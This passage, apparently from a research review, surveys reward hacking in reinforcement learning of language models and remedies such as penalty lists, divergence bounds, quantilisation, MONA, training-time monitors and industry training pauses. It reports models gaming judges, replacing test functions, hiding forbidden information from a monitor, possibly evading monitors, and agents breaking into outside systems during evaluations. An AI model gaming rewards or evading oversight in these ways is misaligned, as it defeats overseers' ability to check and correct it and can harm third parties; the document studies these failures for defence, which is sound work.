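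Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims the answer merely implied, and for a related point in place of the required one. A better judge makes these mistakes less often, but it can't make up for something missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because most criteria reward an answer for including something, which encourages long answers full of claims. Their evidence for this is only correlational.

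They also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They show the policy the rubric, sample some answers, and measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the weak judge's reward was still rising near the end. This method compares the policy only with its own behaviour under the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the rubric.

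Other researchers have tried to fix the rubric or keep the policy from adapting to it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the policy doesn't train against a fixed rubric. To test such remedies, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge with known biases, so researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

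### Training the scorer on what fools it

Another approach is to find outputs that fool the scorer, label them as bad, and train the scorer on them. Zhao and colleagues did this with near-empty answers. They had a model write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained two new scorers on the combined data.

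The new judges rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, although none had appeared in the training data. The larger judge still accepted a single comma as an answer on about 5% of questions in one set. On ordinary answers, the smaller judge agreed with people about as well as before. However, the training examples covered only the openings of answers. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases at the end, such as a claim to have checked the work, could also lead a judge to accept an answer it should reject.

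A fixed set of bad examples can become outdated as the policy changes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a critic alongside the policy. For example, the policy writes a short biography, and the critic picks one claim that it predicts is false. An external verifier then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The critic learns to look for the policy's current weaknesses, and the system doesn't have to check every claim.

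With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the trained policy's claims were correct, compared with 86.7% when the system checked every claim and 72.3% with an ordinary reward model. The method used about 77,000 checks, while checking every claim took 439,000. However, the same Wikipedia check supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the policy could have exploited the check's mistakes without lowering its score. In a second experiment, on code, the outside check ran the program on a test case chosen by the critic. Without an outside check, the critic could earn rewards for false accusations.

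When no outside check exists, people can compare the policy's latest outputs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to repair a reward function that a person wrote by hand:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Fit a correction to the original reward so that it agrees with the comparisons.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

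When the original reward scores the worse of two behaviours higher, the method tends to lower that score rather than raise the other. This makes sense if most harmful errors are overestimates. On simulated tasks that included Pan and colleagues' traffic and pandemic examples, the method matched or outperformed other methods and needed far fewer comparisons. However, a formula supplied the comparisons, whereas a human reviewer might miss a subtle exploit in a long answer. The experiments also did not involve language models.

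### Penalties written during training

Retraining a reward model takes time, and the policy may have to start again with the new one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model and subtract penalties that a language model writes during the run. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. The sample contains two answers to each of 16 prompts.
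2. It looks for a flaw that the reward model seems to reward and that appears in answers to at least two of the prompts. It then writes a penalty for this flaw.
3. Another pass discards the penalty if it overlaps with an existing one.
4. A smaller language model checks every new answer against all the active penalties.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The reward for an answer is

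reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

An answer that scores 1.2 but triggers three penalties therefore ends up at −0.3, while a plainer answer that scores 0.6 and triggers none stays at 0.6. New penalties are written in the background while training continues.

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling replies and short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story model from readers' preferences. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with and without penalties, then scored saved versions on outside benchmarks.

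| Benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling, 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench (stories, 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The runs with penalties ended with a lower reward model score but higher benchmark scores. They still finished slightly below their best checkpoints, so the penalties may have slowed the decline without stopping it.

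The policies trained without penalties developed habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Over 90% of replies had at least one flaw on the penalty list, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also appeared in the models' reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of story-writing reasoning that included the name of the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

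Many of these habits would be harmless in a single reply. A counsellor can start a reply with "Okay", but it becomes tiresome when most replies start that way. Baldo and colleagues tested whether the reward model would detect the repetition if it saw the policy's earlier replies, by training the policy on simulated conversations in which it wrote up to four replies. Without penalties, the benchmark score still fell.

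The benchmark results have some weaknesses. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks. Two other models re-graded the counselling conversations and found a similar or larger benefit, but only the first model graded the stories. About half of the final counselling advantage came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic patterns. The penalties target these patterns, so the results are stronger evidence of less repetitive writing than of better counselling. The patient in the conversations was simulated, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether real people would benefit.

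The method can also respond to a habit only after it has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they did in the other run until a penalty covered them. A flaw that the penalty writer doesn't recognise gets no penalty. And 200 steps is fairly short, half as many as DeepSeek used when it trained R1 against reward models.

### Retraining on the discovered flaws

Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties to try to fix the reward model. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with penalized replies to the same prompts. They added about 15,000 of these comparisons to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%.

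A policy trained against the new reward model still improved on MindEval at first and then got worse. Most of the flaws it exploited were new. For example, it ended conversations with curt replies such as "Night.", perhaps because so many of the penalised replies had been too long. But it also asked several questions at once, a habit the extra comparisons should have discouraged.

The experiment doesn't show that retraining can never work, because the new reward model learned little more about what psychologists value. The old reward model had to rate the preferred replies highly, a language model had identified the flaws in the others, and no psychologist compared the new pairs.

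### How much the scorer can learn

This suggests a broader argument that policies will eventually learn to exploit the reward models used to train them. A policy can get a score for any output it produces, as often as computing power allows, and can learn from each score what the reward model favours. The reward model learns what people want only from labelled examples, which are slow and expensive to make. In Baldo and colleagues' single-turn runs, the policy received 512 scores per step, or about 102,000 over 200 steps. The counselling reward model had learned from about 30,000 human comparisons, and the policy received more scores than that in its first 60 steps.

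Giving both sides the same computing power doesn't remove this imbalance. The reward model's developer can generate any number of strange outputs, but somebody still has to judge which are bad. Sometimes even people can't give a clear answer, because nobody has decided exactly which shortcuts are acceptable.

Measuring the reward model's uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem either. An ensemble estimates uncertainty from disagreement among its members, but they can all be confidently wrong about the same output. A developer would need other information to know where the ensemble is overconfident.

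A few labels may still be enough, because learning to judge answers can generalise further than learning to produce them. A policy has to find a particular output that gets past the reward model, while a reward model that learns to recognise padding can reject millions of padded answers it has never seen. For example, Zhao and colleagues' new judges learned from truncated solutions but also rejected punctuation marks and openings in other languages. The choice of labels also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed fewer comparisons because they collected them on behaviour that the current reward had just encouraged.

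Language models also contain a lot of information about what people want before anyone trains them as judges. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents often acknowledged that their attack was unethical, so a model judging their actions could probably have recognised this too. The scorer didn't use that information. Many current failures may come from scorers that don't use information a model already has, and developers can fix such failures without new human labels.

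It is uncertain how far this advantage extends. Zhao and colleagues' judges had reference answers and needed only to notice that a response was almost empty. Judging a counselling reply is much harder, and the retrained reward model failed at it even after training on thousands of examples of bad replies. Zhou's self-judging experiments also showed that a model can accept convincing wrong answers to problems it could solve itself. Judges may generalise well enough to catch obvious exploits but still miss the subtle ones a policy finds with longer training, unless people keep labelling the policy's newest outputs.

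## How can a model be trained safely on a reward known to be flawed?

If people can't keep labelling everything a policy tries, some flaws will stay in its reward, but a developer can still limit how much the policy exploits them. Early stopping is one way to do this, but it works only if somebody can tell when the true reward has peaked. Other methods keep the policy close to behaviour that people already trust, or stop it from learning plans that nobody would have approved in advance. With any of these methods, the developer gives up some performance.

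### A guaranteed gain

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much true reward a policy must gain if it raises the proxy without moving far from its baseline. They count gains in standard deviations of each reward under the baseline policy. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has departed from the baseline. For each pair of situation and action, the ratio is the new policy's visit count divided by the baseline's. χ² is the average of this ratio over everything the new policy does, minus 1, so it is 0 if nothing has changed.

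The proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder. Under the baseline, the remainder averages 0 and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the baseline times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) of the proxy gain. The rest of the proxy gain is ρ times the true gain, so dividing it by ρ gives the true gain.

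Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 0.5. If χ² is 0.25, the remainder accounts for at most 0.3 of the rise, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If χ² is 1, the remainder could account for up to 0.6, more than the whole rise. The formula then guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 0.125.

The formula guarantees an improvement only if

proxy gain / √χ² > √(1 − ρ²)

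This bound resembles Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, since a correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two rewards and √(1 − ρ²) like its sine. To use the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average proxy reward. The penalty is √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so it is stronger when the proxy is less reliable.

A developer has to measure ρ, which requires knowing the true reward for a sample of the baseline's behaviour. Careful human judgement might provide that reward, and the sample stays valid as long as the baseline stays the same. In self-improving training, each new model may become the next baseline, and the developer would have to measure ρ again whenever that happens.

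The guarantee can also be too conservative to help. It doesn't cover policies that do anything the baseline never does. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the baseline on both rewards, but the formula guarantees no gain for any policy. In those cases, training with the penalty would still prevent a loss, but perhaps only by keeping the policy at the baseline.

### Penalties in practice

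Most RLHF methods already penalise KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities. χ² divergence averages the ratio itself. If a policy makes an output 1,000 times as likely, that output counts for about 7 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average. The policy that exploited heavy-tailed scoring errors at a KL divergence of only 0.0024 would have a χ² divergence of about 10 million.

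Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in visit counts, whereas RLHF penalises changes in the probabilities of single actions. In their insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to give a guarantee like theirs.

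They tested the penalties on the five tasks they had used to check their definition of hacking. The figures are again medians over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Baseline | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
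| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on visit counts beat the baseline on every task, but how close it came to training on the true reward varied widely. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from true-reward training in traffic control and insulin dosing, and about 11% in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, a KL penalty on visit counts scored −48.9, almost as good as the χ² penalty, so changing what the penalty compared mattered more there than changing the divergence.

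The table shows each penalty at the strength that worked best, which a developer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. The formula suggests a strength, but Laidlaw and colleagues also tried much weaker penalties, down to a ten-thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation for the language model.

### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

A system can also limit its optimisation by not always choosing the output with the highest score. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, the system ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution, such as a baseline policy, by proxy reward and draws one at random from the best fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition in which the outputs above the cut-off keep their relative probabilities.

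Drawing at random from the best fraction q of a baseline model's outputs makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one baseline output in 10,000 is disastrous, drawing from the best 1% produces a disaster at most once in 100 attempts on average, even if every disastrous output gets a top score. Drawing from the best 0.01% could produce one every time. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes no output more than n times as likely, but reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit.

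Laidlaw and colleagues' formula shows how much this caution helps. The χ² of a quantilised policy is 1/q − 1. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the baseline's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Drawn from | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best 30% | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |

The guarantee is highest at mild selection and disappears by the time the system draws from the best tenth. These are worst cases, and the guarantee is mainly useful to a developer who can't rely on the two rewards being jointly normal. If they were, the true gain would be 0.8 times the proxy gain, however strict the selection.

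The trusted distribution limits performance too, because the system can't produce anything that the baseline would not. *Embedded Agency* adds that it is unclear where trusted distributions come from or how to estimate their expected error. It also warns that developers will be tempted to lower q, since this seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could set its own cut-off as it gains experience.

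The main weakness of quantilising for self-improvement is that an agent has no special reason to keep doing it when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Even if developers impose the rule in every round, the limits on how much more likely a bad output can become multiply when each round's policy becomes the next round's trusted distribution. Five rounds of drawing from the best 10% could make a bad output 100,000 times as likely as at the start.

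### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Some exploits take several steps, and each step can look harmless by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the reward for setting them up. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it, while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

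ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer judges sensible in advance. If an early step makes a later exploit possible, the exploit's success adds nothing to the early step's reward.

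In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on passing the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten tests with the same answer, which even a bad program could pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA and the same scoring, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

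In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It called a Welsh teacher's debt ratio very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

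MONA's protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decision after it read the policy's summary, the policy learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. MONA therefore gives up correction from results, which AlphaZero got from finished games. This makes sense only if the policy is more likely to corrupt the result than the overseer is to misjudge the plan.

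A policy trained this way won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would be difficult or impossible to find with this method. A developer can compromise by letting some later rewards count. In a small grid world where an agent could block a camera and score twice, counting rewards further ahead made this exploit more likely. But when the approval was noisy, the agent did the task well only if training counted rewards further ahead.

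MONA also doesn't stop exploits that take one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. A policy can also earn reward by persuading the overseer that a bad plan is good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring first and advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was limited. That reason is weaker now that agents have attacked real companies during evaluations.

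### Acting on detected hacks

When an exploit takes one step, a developer can put a monitor in the training loop and change the update for any answer the monitor flags. Researchers compared several ways of doing this while training Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems with a single loophole. The model could write its own version of the function that ran the tests, and that version replaced the real one. The prompt mentioned only the function's name.

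Before training, the model used or tried to use this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. It began to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps, it replaced the tests to pass wrong programs in about 79% of answers, and replaced them in another 14% even though its program was correct.

One intervention penalized flagged answers, and another left them out of the training update. The monitors that flagged answers included one with access to the ground truth, a probe that read the model's internal activity, and a language model judge. The researchers trained with three random seeds.

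| Monitor | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Almost no hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | Almost no hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Language model judge | Mostly prevented, but less learning | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Leaving flagged answers out of the training data protected less than penalising them, because it did not discourage related behaviour. Correct programs that also replaced the tests stayed in the data, so attempts at the hack continued to spread. Penalties discouraged the hack directly, but they also punished honest answers flagged by mistake. At the same flagging accuracy, penalties reduced the model's coding performance slightly more than leaving answers out did.

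A monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would prevent hacking. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it worked better than an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate. In one run with the artificial monitor, the model learned to hack. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it still caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks together, but a few missed hacks can be enough for training to start reinforcing hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal, so an average over three runs does little to predict the next one.

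The researchers also tried inoculation prompting. In some runs, it kept hacking low when they tested the model without the permissive prompt, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

In the runs that learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 points during training. The model may have learned to evade the monitor, though there were too few of these runs to be sure. These results come from one small model and one known loophole. The perfect monitor is useful for comparison, but a developer who had one could repair the reward instead.

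### Letting a model report an impossible task

A penalty doesn't give a model an honest way to succeed if the task has no solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where models can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. According to Anthropic's later assessment of one of its own incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abort its task.

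One proposal is to let the model stop at any point and appeal, by reporting that the task is impossible or that the verifier is wrong. The appeal would have to include evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file, and the model's estimate of how likely the appeal is to succeed. A separate verifier would decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to more expensive checks, and finally to a person. If the appeal succeeded, the developer would discard or restart the attempt and repair the task.

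Rewarding successful appeals directly would encourage a flood of them. The proposal instead scores the model's stated probability, for example with the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.57, so the model does best by being honest about its chances. But a model that never appealed would avoid the penalty altogether, so developers would also have to ask for a probability at random points and include some tasks they know to be impossible.

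Nobody has reported testing the full scheme, which would require extra computing power and reviewers' time. It also adds a judge that a model may exploit by arguing its way out of tasks that are only difficult. The scheme would work best for missing files and broken verifiers because someone can check them quickly. It would help less when a task has a solution that nobody has found.

Anthropic has taken the simpler step of asking outside testers to confirm that each security challenge has a solution before they run it. It also added a misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its own tests. In a simulated version of one of its security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the models correctly said that they were in a simulation.

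### Pauses in training

In 2026, developers also responded to reward hacking by stopping training runs. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and then changed the environments.

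In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Teams had been producing environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and readmitted them only after fixing them. Even so, people sometimes dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

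According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer and told reporters that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its isolated workspaces. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

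OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work being monitored. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

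| Step | Company | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing three days of training | Anthropic | Reward flaws |
| Month-long freeze on environment changes | Anthropic | Reward flaws |
| Pause of higher-risk environments | Anthropic | Containment |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Containment |
| Changes to reward models and graders | OpenAI | Reward flaws |
| Delay of the largest planned run | OpenAI | Both |

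Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have named their training environments as a source of the problem. Better isolation limits the damage from cheating but doesn't change the reward a policy gets for it, so the policy can go on learning the same habits. OpenAI says it is also improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models not to exploit graders. On its safety page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that these improvements extended to grading during reinforcement learning and that, by its own assessment, Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

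The two kinds of response can interfere with each other. If a containment monitor's alarms affect the reward, training may teach the policy to evade the alarms without stopping the behaviour they are meant to detect. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training environments to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. Making the larger run depend on this work resembles requiring a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. This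 matters for reward hacking because a model can learn to cheat, and start cheating, long before anyone considers releasing it.

A safety case for training on a flawed reward would need evidence from outside the training record, since Moya and colleagues proved that no one can tell from the record alone which accepted outputs are wrong. Audits could supply some of that evidence. If the developer also penalised departures from a trusted baseline, the case could include a measured correlation and Laidlaw and colleagues' limit on the loss. Results from smaller training runs are weaker evidence, because Pan and colleagues found that larger networks can suddenly adopt exploits that smaller ones gave no sign of.
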